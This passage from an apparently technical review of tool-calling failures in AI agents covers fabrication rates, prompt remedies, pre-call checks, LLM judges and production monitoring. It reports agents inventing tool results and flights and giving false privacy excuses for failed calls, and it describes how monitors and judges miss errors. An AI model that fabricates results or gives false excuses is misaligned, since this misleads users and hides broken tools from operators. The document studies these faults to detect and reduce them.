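Sethi and colleagues' remedy is an instruction to begin every answer with one of two lines, `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The model must choose `FAILED` whenever the tool did not return a usable value. The instruction lists examples: an error, an empty result, a null, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. A good answer to the balance question would then look like this:

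```text
retrieval_status: FAILED
The account service sent back something unreadable, so I don't have your balance.
```

The researchers compared the status line with two versions of an instruction to check that the payload contained the requested information. All the rows below use the same 688 questions.

| Change to the deployment prompt | Dishonest answers | Answers that became honest | Answers that became dishonest |
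|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.10% | | |
| Verification added | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |
| Verification in place of the instruction to rely on the tool | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
| Status line added | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |

The status line removed 94% of the dishonest answers. It helped less with the framework prompts, where the rate of dishonest answers fell from 28.3% to 6.1% for CrewAI on half of the domains, from 13.4% to 3.6% for LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% for smolagents. A team that adds the line to its own prompt should probably expect a reduction between these and 94%.

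The most important missing test is on tools that work. Every payload in the experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have scored perfectly. Sethi and colleagues do not report how often the line makes a model reject good data. This is a real risk, because Dip and colleagues found that telling models to check a server's consistency made them withhold most of their correct answers. A developer can measure it by running the same prompt on ordinary successful calls and counting how often the model writes `FAILED`.

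The evidence for the status line also comes from a single model. The researchers tested the three additional models with the verification instruction, which reduced fabrication in all of them, but without the status line.

### Why naming a way to fail may work

Sethi and colleagues argue that the verification instructions required the model to answer and gave it no approved alternative. A model might detect that `#Zx!!` is not a balance and still produce one, because the prompt specifies no other output. The status line gives it another way to complete the task.

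Two earlier results fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 stopped inventing public reactions once Usman's form included "insufficient evidence" as an option, and the warned agents in Dip and colleagues' catalogue test did better when they were allowed to leave a count undetermined.

The status line lists the kinds of payload that count as failures, including redacted placeholders, which had caused more dishonest answers than any other defect. It also makes the model state whether the tool call failed before it writes the answer, so everything after `FAILED` continues a response that has already reported a failure. At least 99.7% of the answers that began with `FAILED` were honest reports. Between 46% and 49% of the answers that left the line out were fabrications, so an application should treat a missing line as a warning.

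The paper prints the status-line instruction in full but not the two verification instructions, so it is hard to tell which of these features caused the difference. A cleaner test would give one group of models the list of defects, another the permission to report failure, and a third the required line. Trying the combination takes little effort, so a developer can do so without knowing which part caused the difference.

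### When the model has not seen the problem

Kaynar and colleagues tested a simpler instruction in RetryRealistic, a short clause telling agents to report when data was unavailable and never to make up a value that had not come from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, though the benefit depended on the fault. Correct answers stayed almost level, at 45.6% without the clause and 44.9% with it.

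| Fault | Fabrication without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Truncated data | 38% | 40% |

This honesty clause also gave agents an approved way to fail, yet it removed only about a fifth of the fabrications, perhaps partly because it did not require a verdict in every answer. The tasks also differed greatly. Agents in RetryRealistic could often find the data elsewhere, and their mistakes included wrong totals as well as invented values. Neither research group tested the other's instruction, so the two reductions don't show which wording is better.

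The results for truncated data show more clearly where such instructions stop working. In Sethi and colleagues' version, the response broke off before the requested value, so the value was visibly missing, and only 3.5% of answers were dishonest even without a remedy. In RetryRealistic, truncated data could look complete, so an instruction not to make things up gave the agents no sign that their totals might be wrong.

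A status line would probably fail in the same way. If the people-search server ignores the size filter and returns 160,884 vice presidents, the model will most likely write `OK` because the number appears to answer the question. This could do harm if another program treats `OK` as confirmation that the data is right, because `OK` means only that the model noticed no problem.

To help in these cases, the application has to give the model something to compare the result with. For example, the tool's code could return the original file's row count along with the rows, so that the model can detect when some are missing. The prompt should also permit the agent to report failure, as in Dip and colleagues' test.

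If code can recognise a defect, such as `[REDACTED]` or a null where a number should be, the tool can change the status to an error before the model reads the payload. Sethi and colleagues propose this as future work. Their 0% rate for reported errors suggests that it would help, and it doesn't require the model to follow another instruction.

### False excuses

Only one of the 97 dishonest answers under Sethi and colleagues' deployment prompt was a false excuse, but other prompts can make such excuses more common. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) sent 30 routine requests to agents with 12 business tools. The tools always reported success but returned an empty list, a null, an unfamiliar error code or a record containing only an ID. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3, all of which are now old.

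With a neutral prompt, the agents gave one false excuse in 396 usable runs, or 0.25%. When Singh added an instruction to prioritise user privacy and data security and to withhold restricted, confidential or unauthorised information, they gave 15 in 380 runs, or 3.95%. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records, and the others involved contracts, staff records and user profiles. None involved financial or stock-control tools. In one case, a user asked for a patient's allergy history, the tool returned nothing usable, and the agent blamed privacy and security protocols.

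Some agents might have refused even if the tool had returned the allergy history, because the added instruction told them to withhold confidential information. Singh tested only failing tools, so the experiment can't distinguish excessive caution from an invented explanation for the failed call. Either way, the user would not learn that the call had failed, and the operator might mistake a broken API for a working privacy rule. A prompt that needs privacy rules could also tell the agent to report missing data as a technical problem, although Singh did not test that.

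Singh also classes 56.6% of the answers under the neutral prompt as fabrications. These include answers such as "no transactions found" after an empty list, which is a natural reading of the list, though it was wrong here. The figure largely measures how often agents took an unusable response as proof of absence, not how often they invented records.

### Results from calls that never ran

Agents can also describe a tool's result when no tool has run. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) compares this failure with others on 1,000 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 required a tool that returned a value different from what the model was likely to remember, and the other 250 required no tool.

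All the tool results were usable, and the 19 models in the main comparison added invented details to them in only 0.13% to 2.42% of the tasks that needed a tool. They answered without calling the tool much more often, at 12% to 29%. The best model, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its result faithfully in 86% of these tasks.

Soni left two small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, out of the main comparison because neither executed a call cleanly on the tasks that needed a tool. Several of their answers still credited a named tool and gave plausible values. For Mistral-7B, a parser may have missed real attempts to call the tool. The benchmark's prompt also prescribed a format for answers, which may have encouraged this wording. A user reading such an answer would have had no way to tell that the tool had not run.

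Anthropic tested its own models for a similar behaviour, using prompts that called for a capability the model did not have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of these prompts, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out a fake tool call and a fake result, as though a shell or database had run, while Mythos Preview explained that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. On prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder, Mythos Preview avoided inventing the content 93.8% of the time.

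These figures show a large improvement between models, but they concern tools that were never available, and a model may behave differently after a real call fails. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says the newer model is less likely than its predecessors to make up inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. It also reports that, when the likely harm seems low, the model follows system prompts that ask for a false statement more often than recent Claude models do. The wording of the system prompt may therefore still matter for newer models.

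### The invented flights

A case from a travel product shows how one invented result can spread through a conversation. In *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) compared two versions of an agent at AwardWise, a company that helps people book flights with loyalty points. Both versions ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on saved flight data. In one, the model received the flight records and wrote out a new table after every request. In the other, ordinary software stored the records, applied the filters the model chose and displayed the results directly.

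In one test of the first version, a user asked for flights from London to Rome. A check reported that the search was ready, but the search never ran, so the model had no flight results. When the user asked for options under 10,800 points, the model listed BA234 for 10,000 points and VS123 for 9,500. Neither was in the saved data, where every matching flight cost 7,500 points. The answer had the correct format, so a schema check would have passed it.

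The model then used its own invented flights to answer the next five requests.

| User's request | Flights that really matched | Flights shown |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,800 points | 27 | 2 |
| Morning departures only | 19 | 2 |
| At least two seats | 17 | 2 |
| The cheapest | 1 | 1 |
| All the morning flights again | 19 | 2 |
| The three earliest | 3 | 2 |

In another conversation, the user raised the limit from 30,000 points to 87,499, and the model made up three more flights to fill the wider range.

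Hoang traced part of the problem to the product's prompt, which had led the model to fabricate. In this version, changes to the prompt and other repairs cut the share of searches that never ran from 21.2% to 9.7%. The model still invented some tables, but only where flight data was missing. Across 1,306 answers from before and after the repairs, it never replaced a table it had received with an invented one.

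The repaired version lost real flights from long tables. When Hoang asked it for afternoon departures, it answered correctly 83% of the time with the first 5 rows of a table and 6% of the time with the first 100. The version that kept the records in ordinary software was correct every time in this test. Hoang works for AwardWise, which already used that design, but the comparison ran both versions on the same data.

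Storing the records outside the model also changed what the user saw when no search had run. The software had no records to display, so it showed an empty table instead of two convincing but invented flights. Telling the user that the search had not run would be better still.

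## Checking a call before it runs

Schema validation would accept the booking with Ana Ferreira even if it had a start time in January 2026, a duration of 30 seconds or Tomas Lind's ID. Developers can add further checks on the call before it runs and sends out invitations.

| Check | Input | Output | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | The arguments, plus facts such as today's date | A pass or a list of problems | Misses any rule that nobody wrote |
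| Model that reads the descriptions | The arguments and the schema | Valid, or invalid with a reason | Accepts a value that fits the description but not the request |
| Tracing values to a source | The call, the conversation and the tool documentation | Allow or block | Accepts a value that comes from the wrong place |
| Confidence or internal signals | Token probabilities or the model's activations | A score | Gives a confident error a good score |
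| Model as judge | Part of the conversation and one proposed value | A probability that the value is right | Rejects a correct value whose source it can't see |
| User confirmation | A readable summary of the call | Approve, correct or cancel | The user approves without reading |

### Rules across parameters

Ordinary code can compare parameters with each other and with facts the application already has. For the booking tool, it might look like this:

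```python
def check_booking(args, now, known_ids, calendar):
    start = parse_time(args["start"])
    end = start + seconds(args["duration_seconds"])
    problems = []
    if start <= now:
        problems.append("start is in the past")
    if end - start < minutes(5):
        problems.append("call is under 5 minutes; duration is in seconds")
    if calendar.has_conflict(start, end):
        problems.append("the manager has another meeting then")
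    if args["person_id"] not in known_ids:
        problems.append("person_id is not in any earlier result")
    return problems
```

These rules run almost instantly, give the same result every time and produce a message the model can act on. They would stop the booking for a past date and the 30-second call, but not a booking for January 1 when the manager meant January 8, or one with Tomas Lind, whose ID also appeared in the search results. They can also be too strict, for example by rejecting a four-minute call that someone wants.

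### A model that reads the parameter descriptions

A model can check a call against rules that exist only in a parameter's description. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator in which an agent can rehearse its calls before it uses the real tools. The simulator's validator first applies the schema and then uses a helper model to check whether each argument fits its description. For example, a stock-price tool takes a string called `symbol`, described as a stock ticker. The schema accepts `Apple Inc.` because it is a string, but the helper model should reject it because the ticker is `AAPL`.

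Zhang and colleagues tried three helper models on one set of simple calls. All three accepted every correct argument. GPT-4o caught 71% of the errors that the schema could not catch, GPT-4.1-nano 69% and Qwen-2.5-7B 63%, so a small model did nearly as well as a large one. The helpers were prompted to accept an argument when in doubt, which probably explains both the lack of false alarms and the missed errors. One example in the prompt gives 0 to 12 as the sensible range for a clock hour. On other calls, a helper that took this literally would wrongly reject afternoon times in 24-hour format.

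The printed prompt has the helper compare arguments with their schemas, but according to the paper's main text, the helper also considers the user's task. Without the task, the helper would miss errors such as passing `director` when the user asked for vice presidents.

Argument validation contributed a small part of Gecko's benefit. On a set of longer tasks, the full simulator raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.0% to 72.0%, and accuracy was still 70.5% without argument validation. Most of the gain depended on another model that judged whether the rehearsed calls had completed the task.

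A rehearsal does not show how the real server treats a value. Gecko prompts its simulator to invent realistic records when a search has no data to draw on, so a rehearsed search for `vice_president` would probably succeed even if the real one returned nothing. Zhang and colleagues warn that the simulator is poorly suited to tools with hidden databases. On a benchmark with such databases, they ran the read-only tools for real and simulated only those that change something.

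### Tracing each value to its source

Another approach is to ask where each value came from. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, describe ProvenanceGuard, which checks a call in three stages:

1. **The tool.** Does the tool do what this step requires? If the user asked to request $30 from someone, a tool that sends money fails.
2. **The values.** Can each value be derived from the request or an earlier result? An amount of $300 fails if the user wrote $30. An amount of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
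3. **The interpretation.** Does the context support only one action? If the user says to "handle" a payment request, paying it and declining it are both plausible, so the system blocks the call.

The second stage skips values that the model is supposed to write, such as the body of an email. The third stage withholds the proposed call from the checking model, so that model can't simply justify the agent's choice. After blocking a call, the application can ask the user to confirm or clarify.

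She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a language model judge, which reads the context and the call and gives a verdict in one step. The figures are averages over 11 models.

| | One-step judge | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Wrong runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Correct runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 14.5% |
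| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The near-perfect detection in the first row comes from tasks chosen because the request lacked necessary information. On WorkBench, which has a broader mix of errors, the miss rate ranged from 0.3% with Gemini 3 Flash to 51% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The 14.5% is based on only 34 correct runs. Some of the interruptions on WorkBench may have been justified, because a run can succeed on an ambiguous request by guessing correctly.

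ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's own description of the current step's purpose. If the agent has misunderstood the task, a call can match that description and still be wrong.

Software can record the source of each argument as the agent works instead of reconstructing it later. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) labels each argument as coming from the user's prompt or a tool's output, and removes the labels before the tool runs. However, a value with a known source can still be the wrong one for the call, like Tomas Lind's ID, which came from the search results.

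### Confidence scores

An application can treat low token probabilities as a warning that a call may be wrong. Researchers usually measure such warnings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct call scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two correct calls score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong calls score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct call scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75 out of 100. Random scores would give 50. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen3-8B's activations, and its AUROC was 98.6 on familiar APIs.

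Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested several confidence scores on eight open models with up to 12 billion weights. The best simple score was the probability of the whole call, the product of its token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 76 on a mix of tasks. Generating ten more versions of the call and measuring how much they differed took far more computation and had an AUROC of 72, or 74 when the comparison ignored argument order.

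Sampling works poorly here because models assign high probability even to wrong calls. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to general-knowledge questions. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B added an unwanted `year=1882` to a call. Extra samples mostly repeated the same call with trivial changes in punctuation.

Ye and colleagues also measured accuracy when an application refuses the 30% of calls with the lowest confidence. On their set of parallel calls with several functions to choose from, accuracy among the remaining calls rose from 79% to 86%. Out of 100 calls, about 21 would be wrong without any refusals, and about 10 of the 70 remaining calls would be wrong after refusing 30. The refused calls would therefore include about 11 wrong ones, which is more than refusing at random would catch, and about 19 correct ones.

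### Signals inside the model

A developer who runs an open-weight model can also read its activations. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations at the last token of each call. They ran 18 models with 1 to 70 billion weights and analysed those that got more than 80% of calls right. For most of these models, the probes' AUROC was above 80 at most of the layers tested. Probes on 70-billion-weight models scored about 6 points higher than those on models with around 8 billion weights.

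The probes may detect something more general than particular kinds of mistake. When Yeats and colleagues trained them on some kinds of error, such as wrong values, and tested them on others, such as invented names, many still scored above 75. But the calls were short and clean, and each model made few errors of some types.

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) reports accuracies of 72.7% to 86.4% for a detector that reads only the last layer. Yeats and colleagues found that middle and late layers often worked better than the last. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tests an even earlier signal, the gap in suitability between the top two tools before the model writes anything. Measuring it takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, but its AUROC was only 61 to 78 across four models, with 13 to 61 errors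 per model. Customers who can't see inside the model can't use any of these methods.

### Correct values that judges reject

A judge needs only text, so it can check any model's calls. But Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judges Follow the Reference* that judges often reject correct values that aren't specified in their input.

In one example, a user wants to rent a car at Perth Airport. The agent takes the vehicle's ID from a search result of 8,560 characters. The judge receives only the first 1,000 characters, and the ID appears at character 2,946. All four judges shown in the example reject the correct ID. Cutting long results is common because it saves money and keeps the input short.

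Ma and colleagues tested seven judges. Two of them, CLM and Jev, are models built to return a probability, and the other five are language models with 4 to 27 billion weights. The judges scored values from three benchmarks. FC-RewardBench has single requests, ComplexFuncBench has tasks with several steps and long results, and FinTrace has financial queries.

The researchers sorted values by how they could be derived, much like the five routes described earlier, and called a value visible if it appeared in the part of the conversation the judge received. For each judge and benchmark, they set a threshold *τ* at which it accepted 80% of all correct values. If *A<sub>τ</sub>(p)* is the share of correct values of type *p* that the judge accepts, the derivation gap is

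*Gap<sub>τ</sub>(p)* = *A<sub>τ</sub>*(visible) − *A<sub>τ</sub>(p)*

Suppose a judge checks 100 correct values, of which 80 are visible and 20 are defaults from the schema. It accepts 68 of the visible values (85%) and 12 of the defaults (60%). It accepts 80% overall, and the derivation gap for defaults is 25 points.

On FC-RewardBench, the real gap for defaults was between 14 and 51 points, depending on the judge, even though the inputs were complete and the schema the judge read included the default. Defaults were also correct slightly more often than visible values, at 77% compared with 75%. A larger judge did not eliminate the gap, which was 36 points for the judge with 27 billion weights and 14 for one with 8 billion.

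On ComplexFuncBench, the gap was 56 to 81 points for values whose source had been cut. On FinTrace, it was 23 to 32 points for values with no matching text. The FinTrace gap is weaker evidence against the judges, because some suspicion was reasonable when only 45% of those values were correct.

#### Hiding the right value

A judge that lacks information should be unsure. To test whether this happens, Ma and colleagues moved a value from the user's request into an earlier tool result with eight entries, and had the request identify the right entry by one of its attributes. In one version the right entry came second, where the judge could see it, and in the other it came last, after the point where the result was cut off for the judge. A wrong entry was visible in both versions.

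The four judges had AUROCs between 91.9 and 99.9 when the right entry was visible. Hiding it lowered them to between 39.8 and 49.0, and a score below 50 means that the judge usually scored a wrong value above the right one. When the right value was compared only with the visible wrong entry, the AUROCs were lower still, at 26.7 to 39.9. Three judges recovered to above 98 when they received the full history, but that input was too long for the fourth, CLM.

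The full history did not help with ComplexFuncBench values that match no text in it. Evidence chosen to support a value could also mislead the judges. With added snippets from the history that contained the proposed value, three of the judges accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values, while the largest accepted only 2. Any check that starts from a value and searches for its source carries this risk.

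### Deriving the expected value first

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DeRef, has a second model work out what the value should be before the judge sees the proposed one. This model reads the full history, the function's name and the schema, but not the proposed value. It writes up to three sentences giving the expected value and its source, or reports that the context doesn't determine it. The judge then scores the proposed value with this text in its input.

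One request was for details of someone's internships and didn't name an organisation, so the correct value for the organisation field was the default, "Not specified". All four judges scored this value below their thresholds, even after the researchers added a line restating the default. The judges accepted it when given DeRef's explanation that the default applied because the request named no organisation.

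The table gives AUROC without and with DeRef.

| Judge | FC-RewardBench | ComplexFuncBench | FinTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 72.5 → 89.6 | 63.4 → 85.6 | 83.4 → 89.1 |
| Jev | 90.8 → 93.3 | 75.0 → 88.7 | 89.1 → 93.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.8 → 89.5 | 66.8 → 83.1 | 85.2 → 92.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 92.0 → 93.4 | 78.9 → 95.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 |

In the test with the hidden entry, all four judges' scores rose to at least 98.4. DeRef also beat the evidence-finding step of ProvenanceGuard in every comparison, though Ma and colleagues did not run the full system. DeRef helped little with the FinTrace values that had no matching text, where three of the four gaps did not shrink.

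Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote the expected values, scored 90.3 on ComplexFuncBench when it judged the calls itself with extended thinking and the full history. It scored 95.1 when it read DeRef's text and a shortened history without thinking. Committing to an answer before seeing the proposed call seems to help more than thinking longer about it.

#### Cost and wrong references

Writing one expected value took an average of 2.4 to 7.3 seconds on a single GPU, depending on the benchmark, while the judge took at most 0.12 seconds. Each argument needs its own expected value, so the booking with Ana would need at least four, although they could be written at the same time. If the judge rejects an argument and the agent tries again at the same step, the application can reuse the expected value.

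The judges follow DeRef's text even when it is wrong. A user asked for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon, and the text correctly gave `17:00`. When the researchers changed only that value to `15:00`, all four judges rejected the correct time and accepted the wrong one. Across the first two benchmarks, such swaps lowered the acceptance rate for correct values by 15 to 57 points and raised it for wrong values by 20 to 58 points.

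Without tampering, the deriving model gave the same wrong value as the agent for 1.1% of the wrong arguments on ComplexFuncBench and 8.2% on FC-RewardBench. When it could see the proposed value, these rates rose to 6.6% and 10.9%. A misleading tool result could also steer it towards a wrong value. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't depend on the judge. They didn't test leading commercial models as judges, so the size of the gap in those models is unknown.

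### Asking the user to confirm

Only the manager knows for certain which Friday "next Friday" meant, but a manager who sees `prs_48213` and `2027-01-08T20:00:00Z` is unlikely to spot a mistake. The application therefore has to translate the call into plain language before showing it to the manager.

| In the call | Shown to the manager |
|---|---|
| `"person_id": "prs_48213"` | Ana Ferreira, VP Sales, Quillstone |
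| `"start": "2027-01-08T20:00:00Z"` | Friday, January 8, 2027, 3:00 p.m. New York time |
| `"duration_seconds": 1800` | 30 minutes |
| `send_invitation` left out | Ana will receive an email now |

Ordinary code should generate the summary in the right-hand column by looking up the ID and converting the time. A summary written by the model may describe the intended call instead of the actual one. The summary should also include defaults, such as sending the invitation email.

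People who have to approve every call will probably stop reading the summaries, so the application should ask for confirmation only when a mistake would matter.

### When a check is worth the delay

A check helps by stopping wrong calls, but it also delays every call and rejects some correct ones. On average, it is worth running if

*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *r* × *I* + *D*

where *e* is the share of calls that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong calls the check catches and *H* is the harm each would have done. On the other side, *r* is the share of correct calls it rejects, *I* is the cost of each needless interruption and *D* is the cost of running the check once.

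If 5% of 1,000 calls are wrong, ProvenanceGuard would stop about 41 of the 50 wrong calls and interrupt about 124 of the 950 correct ones, based on its average results on WorkBench and treating each run as one call. That is about three needless interruptions for each error caught, which is worthwhile for a payment but perhaps not for a change to a private to-do list. If only 1% of calls are wrong, there are about 16 needless interruptions for each error caught. The same check is therefore less worthwhile for a better agent, unless its remaining errors are more serious.

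The harm *H* is usually smallest for reads. ProvenanceGuard skips read-only tools for this reason, and running an ordinary search and examining the response often takes less work than checking the call first. But a wrong ID from a search can end up in a later booking, so the check on the booking should compare it with the original request instead of relying on the latest search result.

For writes, it matters most whether someone can undo the action. The manager can cancel a booking but can't unsend the invitation. A developer can sometimes make an action less harmful, for example by saving an email as a draft or holding it for a minute before sending. Where that isn't possible, a check is worth a few seconds' delay. ProvenanceGuard took 2.9 seconds per case with a fast commercial model, and its average cost across four commercial models was 1.1 cents.

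Rejecting a correct call can waste time, and in an overnight job, where nobody is there to overrule the check, it may cause the task to fail. An agent told that its correct value is wrong may also replace it with an incorrect one. A rejection should therefore lead to a second look at the call, and the message to the agent should make clear whether the check found a definite error or only failed to find support for the call.

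Confidence scores are more useful for choosing which calls get that second check than for refusing calls. In the example from Ye and colleagues' results, the 30 least certain calls in every 100 contained 11 of the 21 errors. If the application sent those 30 to a slower check, most of the 19 correct calls among them would run a few seconds late instead of being refused. The other 10 errors would still go through, so an irreversible call needs the slower check or a user's approval whatever its score.

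## Monitoring calls and answers in production

Some wrong calls will get past any check, and a correct call can still return bad data. A developer needs a record of every step between the request and the answer to find out later what happened. Most examples in the table are failures from earlier sections.

| What to record | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The user wanted certified pre-owned cars, and the model searched for `used` |
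| The version of the schema | The provider renamed a job level, but the model still had last month's list |
| The model's raw output | The output broke off before the size filter, and the parser repaired it |
| The parsed arguments | The model wrote `51-200` instead of `51,200` |
| The request as sent | An adapter changed a scroll of 200 pixels to 500 |
| The status code and any error flags | The server returned a 500, and the tool's code passed on an empty list |
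| The payload | A tool returned half the rows of a file |
| Retries and their times | A booking went through twice after a timeout |
| The answer | The model listed flights that no search had returned |

A fault often appears as a difference between two records of the same call. If the model's raw output contains a size filter but the request sent to the API does not, the software between the model and the API removed the filter. All the records for one call need a shared ID, because a busy assistant's logs mix thousands of conversations.

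### What standard tracing leaves out

Many companies collect these records with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for them. Its name for the record of one operation is a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what to store about tool calls:

| Field | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Tool name | Recommended |
| Call ID | Recommended if available |
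| Error type | Required if the operation ended in an error |
| Arguments | Only if the developer opts in |
| Result | Only if the developer opts in |
| Definitions of the available tools | Only if the developer opts in |

With the default settings, the people search with `51-200` leaves a span with a name, an ID, a duration and no error, and so does a correct search. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, warns that a count of protocol errors also misses MCP's tool execution errors, even though the tool reports those errors explicitly.

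OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added tool definitions and call details, and version 1.39 added MCP. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* explains that the conventions now have their own repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that on August 21, 2026, the repository had no official release and still marked the conventions as in development. Developers should expect some field names to change. They will probably also want to add their own fields, such as the schema version and the number of records returned.

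Recording arguments and results is optional mainly because they are often large and may contain personal data. A people search returns names and employers, and a medical assistant's payloads could contain allergy histories. For production systems where size or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span.

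A good log stores the record count for every call, along with full payloads for a random sample and for any call that one of the measures below flags. Keeping full payloads only for calls that ended in an error would save space, but it would discard the evidence for every silent failure. Deleting the payloads after a few weeks limits the privacy risk, but some silent failures last longer than that.

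### Measures that can reveal a silent failure

| Measure | What it may reveal | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of empty results for each parameter value | The server does not recognise the value | Few records match it |
| Result count with and without a filter | The server ignores the filter | Every record already matches |
| Values outside the known vocabulary | The model invented a value | The provider added a new one |
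| The same call repeated in one conversation | The agent is stuck on an unusable result | The user asked again |
| Numbers in the answer that no payload contains | The model invented or miscopied a figure | The model calculated a total |

Only the filter comparison needs extra calls. A scheduled differential probe would make these calls and also show when a provider changes how its server treats bad values. If the schema has no enum, the application can keep a list of values that have returned records before. A team that uses the status line can also count answers marked `FAILED`, though this finds only problems the model detected.

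Each measure detects a different failure. Tracking the share of empty results would reveal the `vice_president` failure but not the `51-200` one, which would be much easier to detect by checking whether several size ranges all return exactly 160,884 people.

### Setting an alarm for empty results

Suppose 5% of people searches normally return nothing, and the assistant makes 400 searches a day. The share will vary by chance, and its standard deviation is

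√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

On a typical day, about 20 of 400 searches return nothing. An alarm set three standard deviations above this baseline would go off at about 8.3%, or 34 empty searches. A rise to 12%, or 48 empty searches, is more than six standard deviations above normal and very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 40 searches a day, the standard deviation would be 3.4 percentage points, and 12% would be unremarkable.

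The share of empty results across all searches can hide a failure that affects one parameter value, so it helps to calculate the share for each value. If 8 of the 400 searches use `vice_president` and all 8 come back empty, the overall share rises only to about 7%, which is too little to trigger the alarm. But if each search had a 5% chance of being empty, the probability of all 8 coming back empty would be about 4 in 100 billion.

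Monitoring many values produces false alarms. By chance, roughly one check in 700 gives a result more than three standard deviations above normal. A team that checks 500 values every hour would get about 17 false alarms a day, so it needs a stricter threshold or fewer checks. The formula also assumes that searches are independent. If an agent repeats the same empty search ten times, it adds ten empty results to the count, unless the software counts each distinct search once per conversation.

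An alarm of this kind detects changes, so it will miss a fault that has been there from the start. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the server had never recognised `engineering` as a department. A monitor installed on the first day would have set its baseline from empty results for that department. Someone should therefore look at the values with the highest shares of empty results, even if those shares have not changed.

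### Checking an answer before the user sees it

Alarms find patterns across many calls, usually after users have received the answers. Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that can step in while an agent is still working. It uses a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents it supervised. Once an error has appeared, this model reviews every step and can send the agent up to five corrections per run. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor applies four checks, three of which are ordinary code:

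1. **Grounding.** Code picks out the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tools' outputs. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value to check, such as "The analysis is complete", the agent has to state its result, and the code checks again.
3. **Recomputing.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code calculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that differs.
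4. **Drift.** For the remaining answers, the second model checks whether the agent answered a materially different question from the one in the task.

The recomputing check runs before the grounding check can reject an answer. Otherwise, the monitor would reject correct totals, since a total usually does not appear in any single row. After a rejection, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its answer once, so a correct answer rejected by mistake is not necessarily lost.

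The monitor improved results on the runs with planned faults in RetryRealistic, the researchers' test environment.

| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without the drift check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The weakest agents gained most. Correct answers rose from 19% to 39% of runs for Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 5.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points. Some of the weak agents' gain may come from a stronger model's advice on what to try next. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of the checks on the final answer. The advice also accounts for most of the overhead, at an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with 11 steps by the agent.

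The recomputing check rejected some correct answers because it mishandled tasks that asked for a derived value, such as a total converted into another currency. Fixing this might increase the gains.

#### Why truncated data gets through

When a tool returned truncated data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift check, the rate was 40.7%, slightly higher than with no monitor. One reason for the small reduction is that the monitor activates only after an error, and truncated data does not produce one. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

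Even an active monitor would often have accepted the wrong answer. When the agent totalled only half the rows of a file, a check that recomputed the total would have added up the same rows, got the same wrong total and passed the answer. The monitor would need the original file's row count, or something like it, to catch the error.

#### Why asking for a verdict failed

An early version of the monitor asked a model whether the final answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. Kaynar and colleagues explain that the model was judging correctness without any way to verify it. In the later version, they tell the model that code has already checked the numbers and that it should judge only whether the agent answered the right question.

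### Reviewing recorded runs

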